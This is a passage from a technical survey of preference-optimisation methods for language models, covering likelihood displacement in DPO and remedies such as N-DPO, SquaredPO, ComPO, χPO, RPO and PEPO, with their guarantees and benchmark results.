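To find the pairs that cause displacement in real datasets, Razin, Malladi and colleagues derived a similarity measure. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden representations before each token of the chosen and the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A high score predicts that training on the pair will make the chosen response less likely. The researchers ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained separately on groups of 512 pairs. Chosen responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a measure, did not predict this loss of probability.

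Their main experiment was meant to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other responses, and a reward model broke ties. Since the models already refused most requests, both responses were refusals for more than 70 percent of the prompts.

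DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Training had shifted probability from the chosen refusals to responses that complied with the harmful requests. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety cannot explain the result.

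Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop. Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response also prevented it, but filtering increased the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15 percent of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals fell again when more were kept. It is unusual for this many pairs in a dataset to cause harm, but the conditions that led to it are less unusual, because a policy that writes both responses to a prompt, as in self-labelling, will often produce similar responses.

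### When a fall accompanies better answers

Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has improved many general-purpose models despite displacement, which suggests that displacement is often benign in such models. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) examined this more directly in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each with six settings. They then used a reward model to compare the policies' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chatbots.

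Neither a higher probability of the chosen responses nor a wider margin reliably led to better answers. When the researchers plotted the estimated chance of beating GPT-3.5 Turbo against the log-probability of the chosen responses, a quadratic curve fit with about 25 percent less error than a straight line. A quadratic can never fit worse than a line, but a reduction this large supports a peak at an intermediate log-probability. Policies that gave the chosen responses a very high probability were better at recalling facts, while those that gave them a slightly lower probability produced more varied output and better answers to the open-ended prompts.

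This makes sense if the chosen responses are better than the rejected ones but not the best possible, as in the simulation by Song and colleagues.

Shi and colleagues propose two signs that the fall in probability has gone too far, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. One is a drop in the entropy of the distribution over these tokens after an initial rise, which means that other tokens are overtaking those in the chosen responses. The other is a decline in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes the output more random. Unlike the loss or the margin, these signs tracked declining performance in the experiments. The evidence is a correlation across training runs, and performance was measured with a reward model rather than human ratings.

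### Holding the pair's total probability steady

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trace displacement to the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ that cancels in the derivation of DPO. Without it, they argue, nothing in the loss keeps the implicit reward properly normalised. Since a language model's own probabilities always add up to 1, this amounts to the null-space argument in other terms, but it leads to a simple penalty on changes in the pair's total probability:

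$$\mathcal{R} = \lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2, \qquad \bar\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

Suppose three one-token responses A, B and C start with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and B is preferred to A in the only labelled pair. The policies (0.05, 0.15, 0.8) and (0.175, 0.525, 0.3) have the same DPO loss, but the penalty is $1.57\lambda$ for the first and zero for the second. The penalty is much weaker for long responses, because $\bar\pi$ is an average probability per token. If that average falls by 1 percent for two 100-token responses, each response loses 63 percent of its probability, but the penalty is only $0.0001\lambda$.

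N-DPO combines this penalty with a length-normalised DPO loss. Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback for one epoch. The table compares N-DPO with DPO, and with DPO plus a term that raises the probability of the chosen response. It gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the average change on seven benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, in points:

| Training | Mistral-7B, win rate | Llama-3.1-8B, win rate | OLMo-7B, win rate | Mistral, benchmarks | Llama, benchmarks | OLMo, benchmarks |
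|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 | – | – | – |
| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 | −2.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | 25.0 | 9.9 | −1.0 | +3.0 | +0.7 |
| DPO with the extra term | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 | +3.9 | +0.5 | −4.9 |

N-DPO did better than DPO on both measures with every model. The largest relative gain in win rate was about 15 percent, for Llama, although the paper's abstract gives more than 20 percent. Adding the same penalty to SimPO helped OLMo but slightly lowered the length-controlled win rates of the other two models. For Llama, the accuracy of the implicit reward rose from 68.2 to 75.0 percent on HelpSteer2, which was not in the training data, but fell from 59.6 to 58.7 percent on HH-RLHF.

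Im and colleagues also found that displacement is concentrated in a few tokens. In Llama's responses, DPO changed the log-probability of most tokens by less than 2.5, but the largest drop within a response was typically around 10. A drop of 10 in a single token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the other tokens are unchanged. This would explain how a policy can keep writing well while the probability of the recorded responses appears to collapse.

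### Replacing the KL divergence

Pipano and colleagues trace the problem to the divergence in DPO's objective. The KL divergence belongs to a family of measures of the form $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, f\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, with $f(t) = t\log t$. Summed over all responses, it is never negative. But they show that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the recorded responses. For a single response, $t\log t$ has its minimum, $-0.37$, at $t = 1/e$, so this partial penalty is lowest when each recorded response has 37 percent of its reference probability. They prove that the optimal policy for that objective reduces each recorded response to 37 percent or less of its reference probability if some unseen response has an equal or higher reward.

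To remove this incentive, $f$ must have its minimum at $t = 1$ or above. The derivation of a DPO-style loss also requires the slope of $f$ to go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. SquaredPO uses $f(t) = \tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which meets both conditions. Its loss replaces the log-ratio $\log t$ with $(\log t)/t$, which has the same effect as a $\beta$ that grows as a response becomes less likely.

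The change also means that probabilities need to shift much less to produce a given margin. With $\beta = 0.01$, as in their experiments, DPO needs a log-ratio difference of 220 to predict a preference of 90 percent. SquaredPO makes the same prediction when the rejected response falls to 1.8 percent of its reference probability, a log-ratio of about −4, and the chosen response's probability is unchanged.

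In the four-epoch runs on Reddit summaries, DPO's win rate against the starting model dropped to 34.7 percent, while SquaredPO's was 50.8 percent after one epoch and 51.0 percent after four. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6 percent kept losing probability in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.2 percent under SquaredPO.

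SquaredPO prevented the decline, but its policy was barely better than the starting model at any point. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-controlled win rate after one epoch was 29.2 percent, about the same as DPO's 29.6. The researchers had not tuned SquaredPO's settings. The experiment cannot show that displacement caused DPO's decline, because SquaredPO changes both how far the log-ratios have to move and where the probability goes.

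### Learning from pairs that are hard to tell apart

Filtering similar pairs discards whatever they could teach. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, instead keep them for a second stage of training that does not use the gradient of a preference loss. Their method, ComPO, first sets aside the pairs whose two log-probabilities under the reference policy differ by at most 3, and trains with DPO on the rest. It then uses the pairs set aside as follows:

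1. Add a small random change to the weights of the output layer, and repeat this 1,600 to 1,800 times from the same starting point.
2. For each change, check whether the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely.
3. Combine the changes into one direction, counting those that passed the check positively and the others negatively.
4. Move the weights in that direction if more than 20 percent of the changes passed.

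A change that lowers both probabilities fails the check, although it could reduce the DPO loss. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback:

| Starting model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without the low-margin pairs | The same, followed by ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned base | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
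| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned base | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

ComPO added 1 to 3 points for every model, while leaving out the low-margin pairs alone made little difference. Results on the other tests were less consistent. On Arena-Hard, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 10.5 percent with ComPO and 14.4 percent with DPO, and the other three models' scores hardly changed. The results come from single runs, and the gains may be partly due to the extra stage of training.

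The effect on individual pairs was in the intended direction but tiny. In one trial with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chosen response's log-probability rose from −46.76 to −46.73 and the rejected response's fell from −47.41 to −47.52.

### Where the explanations disagree

The divergence account predicts that every recorded response becomes less likely, at least under the partial penalty. But in the CHES experiment, DPO with its usual KL-based loss made the chosen responses more likely when they were sufficiently different from the rejected ones. The choice of divergence may therefore allow displacement, while the similarity between the two responses determines whether it happens. Missing normalisation also can't explain why the outcome differs between pairs, since it applies equally to all of them.

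The results on filtering also seem to conflict, but the two studies measured different things. Removing similar pairs reversed the loss of refusals, while removing low-margin pairs did almost nothing for general chat. Two responses can have nearly equal probabilities and completely different content, and Chen and colleagues consider the log-probability margin an imperfect sign of an ambiguous pair. Most pairs in the refusal experiment were also of the harmful kind.

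Reports differ on whether it helps to raise the probability of the chosen response directly. According to Shi and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron added a loss term that does this to stabilise training, and it protected refusals in the SORRY-Bench experiment. In the N-DPO comparison, however, the same kind of term left Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B with lower win rates than before any preference training. The effect probably depends on the weight of the term and the quality of the chosen responses. If those responses are worse than what the model would write by itself, making them more likely makes the model worse.

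## Methods with guarantees when the data cover few responses

IPO and reward distillation do not limit how likely a response outside the data can become. Three other methods address this with pessimism, an idea from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past decisions. A pessimistic method assumes that a response has a low reward when the data contain little evidence about it.

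### A rare response with a lucky record

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt with A 99 percent of the time and with B 1 percent of the time. If it generated both responses in each of 200 preference pairs, only about four pairs compare A with B, and nearly all the others contain A twice. If B wins three of the four, the best-fitting reward difference is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, in B's favour. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO then multiplies the odds of B by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, and the new policy produces B 99.8 percent of the time. But even if people prefer A in 60 percent of comparisons, there is an 18 percent chance that B wins at least three of the four.

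Wrongly choosing B lowers the average reward much more than wrongly choosing A. Let $\Delta$ be the true reward of A minus that of B. Compared with the reference policy, always answering A changes the average reward by $0.01\Delta$, and always answering B changes it by $-0.99\Delta$. A pessimistic method therefore subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from B's estimated lead. After three wins in four, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1.15, so subtracting one standard error removes the whole lead, and the policy stays with A.

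### Covering one good policy

The coverage coefficient of a policy $\pi$ measures how well responses from the reference policy represent the responses that $\pi$ would write:

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

It is 1 for the reference policy itself, 1.01 for a policy that always answers A, and 100 for one that always answers B. A method achieves single-policy concentrability if its shortfall against any comparison policy $\pi^*$ depends on coverage only through the coefficient of $\pi^*$. With $J$ for the average true reward, $\hat\pi$ for the trained policy and $n$ for the number of pairs, such a guarantee has the form

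$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{C^{\pi^*}/n}$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ omits factors that depend on the range of rewards and the size of the model class. Known bounds for DPO instead contain the largest coefficient of any policy, which corresponds to global coverage. In the example, this coefficient is 100 rather than 1.01, even if the only aim is to match the policy that always answers A.

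The guarantee protects against over-optimisation because it holds for every comparison policy at once, including the reference policy. With enough pairs, the trained policy cannot be much worse than the model it started from, however poorly the data cover other responses. DPO can end up much worse than its starting model, as it did after four epochs on Reddit summaries. The guarantee does not ensure that training finds the best response. If B really is better, matching the policy that always answers B takes about 100 times as many pairs.

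### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, trace DPO's weakness to its penalty. Suppose a learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ on responses from the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average error on responses from another policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\text{error}|\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|\text{error}|\right] \le \sqrt{C^{\pi}}\;\varepsilon$$

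The coefficient $C^\pi$ equals $1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$, where $D_{\chi^2}$ is the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Penalising this divergence therefore penalises how wrong the reward might be. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, which grows much more slowly than the ratio itself. If a policy gives half its probability to a response that the reference policy writes once in a million times, the KL divergence is only 6.2, but $C^\pi$ is 250,000 and the reward error could be 500 times $\varepsilon$.

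The two penalties also differ in how far they let a reward raise a response's probability. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as before. When the objective also includes a chi-squared penalty, the limit is roughly $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

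Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) applies both penalties with the same weight. The chi-squared penalty provides the pessimism. The KL penalty keeps every probability above zero, without which the formula that turns a policy into a reward would not work. Repeating the DPO derivation with both penalties replaces $\log t$ with $t + \log t$, where $t$ is the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability:

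$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\text{clip}_{2R}\big[\beta\phi(t_w) - \beta\phi(t_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad \phi(t) = t + \log t$$

The clipping keeps the difference between $-2R$ and $2R$. If a chosen response goes from 5 to 10 times its reference probability, DPO's $\log t$ grows by 0.7, while $\phi(t)$ grows by 5.7. The policy can therefore fit a strong preference without making the chosen response far more likely.

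Huang and colleagues illustrate the effect with four responses. Suppose the model can represent only two reward functions. Both give $y_1$ a reward of 0.5 and $y_4$ a reward of 0. One gives $y_2$ a reward of 1 and $y_3$ a reward of 0, and the other does the reverse. The first is correct, but the data contain neither $y_2$ nor $y_3$, which happens with about 12 percent of datasets of ten pairs at the reference probabilities below. Both functions then fit equally well, and training may select the wrong one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the resulting policies are as follows:

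| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ (best) | $y_3$ | $y_4$ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | under 0.1% | 94% | under 0.1% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 0.2% | 26% | 1.6% | 0.36 |

With the same wrong reward function, DPO loses almost all the reward that the reference policy had, while χPO improves on the reference policy. DPO also makes the recorded responses $y_1$ and $y_4$ less likely, which is a form of likelihood displacement.

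A larger $\beta$ would help DPO too. At $\beta = 0.5$ its average reward is 0.33, but such a large $\beta$ also limits how much the policy improves where the data are good. For a version with a second prompt, Huang and colleagues prove that, with constant probability, DPO's shortfall is at least of order $1/\log n$ for any $\beta$, while χPO's is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Halving an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ takes four times as many pairs, whereas halving one that shrinks as $1/\log n$ means going from, for example, 10,000 pairs to 100 million.

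### What the χPO guarantee assumes

χPO's general guarantee has the single-policy form above, multiplied by $V e^{2R}$ and a factor for the size of the model class. Here $V$ limits how far apart the implicit rewards of any two responses may be. *SquareχPO* (2025), an extension to private and corrupted labels, attributes the guarantee to the added term $t$. The bound requires a value of $\beta$ suited to the comparison policy, whose coefficient developers don't know. With a $\beta$ chosen without that knowledge, $C^{\pi^*}$ replaces its square root, so a coefficient of 100 raises the bound by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

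χPO's guarantee depends heavily on the limit $V$. Its loss, like DPO's, contains only recorded responses, so it does not by itself determine the probability of the others. In the earlier example with four labellers and reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the policy (0.012, 0.004, 0.984) also minimises the χPO loss. The guarantee excludes this policy only because the policy's implicit rewards for $y_3$ and $y_2$ are 11 apart, which would exceed a limit of, say, 5. Huang and colleagues say developers can measure and control $V$ in practice, for instance by clipping. But the clipping in their loss acts only on recorded pairs, so it cannot enforce the limit for an unrecorded response.

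### χPO on Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a common baseline in percent, with standard errors over three seeds:

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
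| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO perform almost equally at the usual setting of one epoch with $\beta = 0.05$, but a bad choice of $\beta$ or too many epochs harms χPO far less. Some of this robustness may come from a stronger penalty, since χPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did at the same $\beta$. χPO also lost 8 points between the second and fourth epochs at $\beta = 0.05$, so it reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Switching from DPO to χPO changes one line of code and adds almost no computation.

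### A supervised loss derived from an adversary

Many developers already add a supervised loss on the chosen responses to DPO. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show that this loss can act as pessimism. They call the combination Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), and derive it from a contest between a policy and an adversary that chooses the reward function:

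$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big] - \eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathcal{L}_R(r) \Big\}$$

The last term is the reward-model loss, which penalises the adversary for contradicting the preference data. Among rewards that fit the data about equally well, the adversary chooses one that scores the policy's responses low relative to those of a baseline policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The weight $\eta$ sets the strength of this pessimism. The best policy against this adversary avoids responses whose high reward is not well supported by the data.

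Three steps lead from this contest to a practical loss:

1. Reverse the order of the maximum and the minimum, so that the adversary chooses first. Under certain conditions this does not change the solution.
2. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the one from the DPO derivation, and the maximum of the policy's part is $\beta \log Z(x)$.
3. What remains besides the reward-model loss is $-r(x,y') + \beta\log Z(x)$, which equals $-\beta\log\big(\pi(y' \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\big)$. The reference probability is constant, so only the log-probability of the baseline response matters for training.

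The result is the DPO loss plus an imitation term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big]$$

In practice, Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses as the baseline. In the example with four labellers, the policies (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) had the same DPO loss. The new term's average of $-\log\pi_\theta$ is 0.56 for the first and 1.48 for the second, so the RPO loss is lower for the policy that never writes the unseen response. This would be true even if the unseen response were the best of the three.

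The shortfall against any covered policy is guaranteed to shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ if rewards are bounded, the reward class contains the true reward, and the data cover the baseline. The bound on this shortfall grows with the square of a coverage coefficient. This coefficient counts only reward errors the model class can make, so it may be smaller than the one for χPO.

Reversing the order in the first step needs a further condition, which holds if the average of any two reward functions in the class is also in the class. This is true of linear models but not, in general, of neural networks of a fixed size. In Huang and colleagues' four-response example, the class lacks the average of the two mirror-image reward functions. Both functions produce the same imitation loss, so RPO can still choose the policy that writes $y_3$ 94 percent of the time. If the class also contains their average, which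 gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ a reward of 0.5 each, the imitation term favours it. The policy then writes $y_1$ 83 percent of the time and has an average true reward of 0.50.

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, from the Mistral and Gemma families, with the same settings for both methods apart from the extra loss:

| Test | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
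|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |

In direct comparisons on 150 held-out prompts, RPO beat DPO 56 and 54 percent of the time, both within two standard errors of an even split. The gains are consistently positive but small. As evidence of less over-optimisation, Liu and colleagues report that the chosen responses kept a higher probability under RPO. This is weaker evidence than a win rate, because in the Command R experiments a moderate fall in this probability could accompany better answers. RPO adds almost no computation to training, since DPO already computes the log-probability of every chosen response.

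### An ensemble trained on separate data

χPO assumes that the reference policy wrote the recorded responses, and RPO needs a baseline policy that the data cover. Neither condition is certain when a small model learns from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), the method of Barla and colleagues, avoids both assumptions by measuring uncertainty through disagreement:

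1. Split the preference pairs into $L$ equal parts that do not overlap.
2. Train a separate policy on each part with a slightly modified DPO loss.
3. When answering a prompt, give each response the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

The modified loss makes each policy rely less on preferences estimated from few comparisons. In the theoretical version, a response that won $k$ of $m$ comparisons is treated as having won a share of $k/(m+2)$. Three wins out of four then count as 50 percent, which is no preference, while 75 out of 100 count as 73.5 percent. In the experiments, Barla and colleagues replaced this correction with a constant and found that the size of the constant made little difference.

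Most of the pessimism comes from the third step. Suppose two policies give three responses probabilities of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.60, 0.05, 0.35). Taking the lower probability for each response gives 0.60, 0.05 and 0.10, which rescale to 0.80, 0.07 and 0.13. The response with the same probability under both policies gains probability, and the other two lose the extra probability that only one policy gave them. The exact method also corrects each policy's values by a prompt-dependent factor, because implicit rewards have no common zero point.

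Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee in which the coverage coefficient is measured relative to the unknown distribution that produced the data. They show the benefit in an example with three possible responses. The best response makes up 93 percent of the data but has a probability of only 0.025 percent under the reference policy. Its coverage coefficient is therefore 1.1 relative to the data and 4,000 relative to the reference policy. χPO treats this response as poorly covered and selects a worse one, while PEPO selects the best one once there are enough data. When the reference policy matches the data distribution, both methods do better than DPO.

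In the UltraFeedback runs where DPO over-optimised, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, with three policies for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. The next table gives win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with each method at its best epoch and Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge:

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 ± 1.5% | 70.7 ± 1.6% | 69.7 ± 1.6% |
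| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 ± 1.2% | 82.8 ± 1.3% | 72.4 ± 1.6% |

PEPO's lead of 4 to 5 points over χPO is larger than sampling error, but all runs used one random seed. The comparison with the supervised loss is less fair, because Barla and colleagues applied that loss to both the chosen and the rejected responses, whereas Liu and colleagues had applied it only to the chosen ones.

PEPO's extra computation comes mainly after training, when it generates responses. The policies are LoRA additions to one frozen model, and each trains on a fraction of the data, so total training computation stays about the same. To sample exactly from the combined distribution, one policy writes a whole response and the method accepts it with a probability that depends on the lowest value. As the policies diverge, the method rejects almost every response, and an evaluation on AlpacaEval 2 took about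 80 hours on one A100 processor. The reported results come instead from combining the policies token by token, which took 1.25 hours but still requires every policy to process every token. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights, so Barla and colleagues consider it unsuitable as an intermediate stage. It therefore can't directly replace DPO in pipelines such as Tülu 3, where reinforcement learning follows.

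### How far the theory reaches language models

PEPO's proof gives every combination of prompt and response its own parameters. Its bound contains the square of the number of possible responses, and that square exceeds $10^{100}$ even for answers of ten tokens. The theorem also requires many more policies than are used in practice. For a single prompt with 20 possible responses and a 5 percent chance of failure, it requires 32, but Barla and colleagues found that three worked best in a simulation of that size. The experiments therefore support the method more than they support the bound.

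χPO's guarantee covers neural networks, but the network must be able to represent the ideal policy exactly. The one-parameter example of Gopalan and colleagues shows how DPO can fail without such an assumption, and nobody can verify it for a language model. The factor $e^{2R}$ is another obstacle, since it is already about 22,000 if rewards range from 0 to 5.

Even single-policy coverage can be too strong a requirement. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of $C^\pi$ is at least the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the reference policy. With the 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, $C^{\pi}/n$ therefore exceeds 1 for any policy at a KL divergence above 11.4. The DPO policies of Song and colleagues reached KL divergences several times larger. For policies that far from the reference, χPO's bound is uninformative, although it can still protect against falling well below the starting model.

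All three guarantees also rely on the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences can be cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, showing that a response is hard to beat requires knowing how it compares with responses outside the data. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can then have a guarantee based on single-policy concentrability alone, even if the true preference model is known to be one of two. Their iterative version of χPO handles this case but needs broader data coverage.

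### Coverage of prompts

A dataset may have no prompts from the domain where developers want to use the model, even if it contains many good responses to every prompt it does have. Liu and colleagues extend their guarantee to new prompts by multiplying the bound by the largest ratio between a prompt's probability in the new setting and its probability in training. If mathematics questions make up 1 percent of the training prompts and half of the new ones, this ratio is at least 50. If a kind of prompt in the new setting never occurs in training, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

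To check this condition, Liu and colleagues reduced numerical representations of the prompts from 1,536 dimensions to two and plotted them. The AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench prompts fell in roughly the same region as the training prompts. Prompts that overlap in two dimensions can still be far apart in the original 1,536, so the plot cannot establish that the ratio is small.

The policies in the RPO and PEPO experiments were trained on other datasets and then tested on AlpacaEval 2, so the test prompts were new, but they were general instructions much like the training prompts. The χPO experiment used the same collection of Reddit posts for training and evaluation. None of the three papers repeats the test of moving from Reddit posts to news articles, or compares the loss of quality on familiar and unfamiliar domains.

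PEPO's rejections could serve as a warning on unfamiliar prompts, because its sampler rejects more responses when the policies disagree. Barla and colleagues suggest letting the model answer "I do not know" after too many rejections, but leave this for future work. But all the policies start from the same model, so they may also agree on a mistake when a prompt is unfamiliar.
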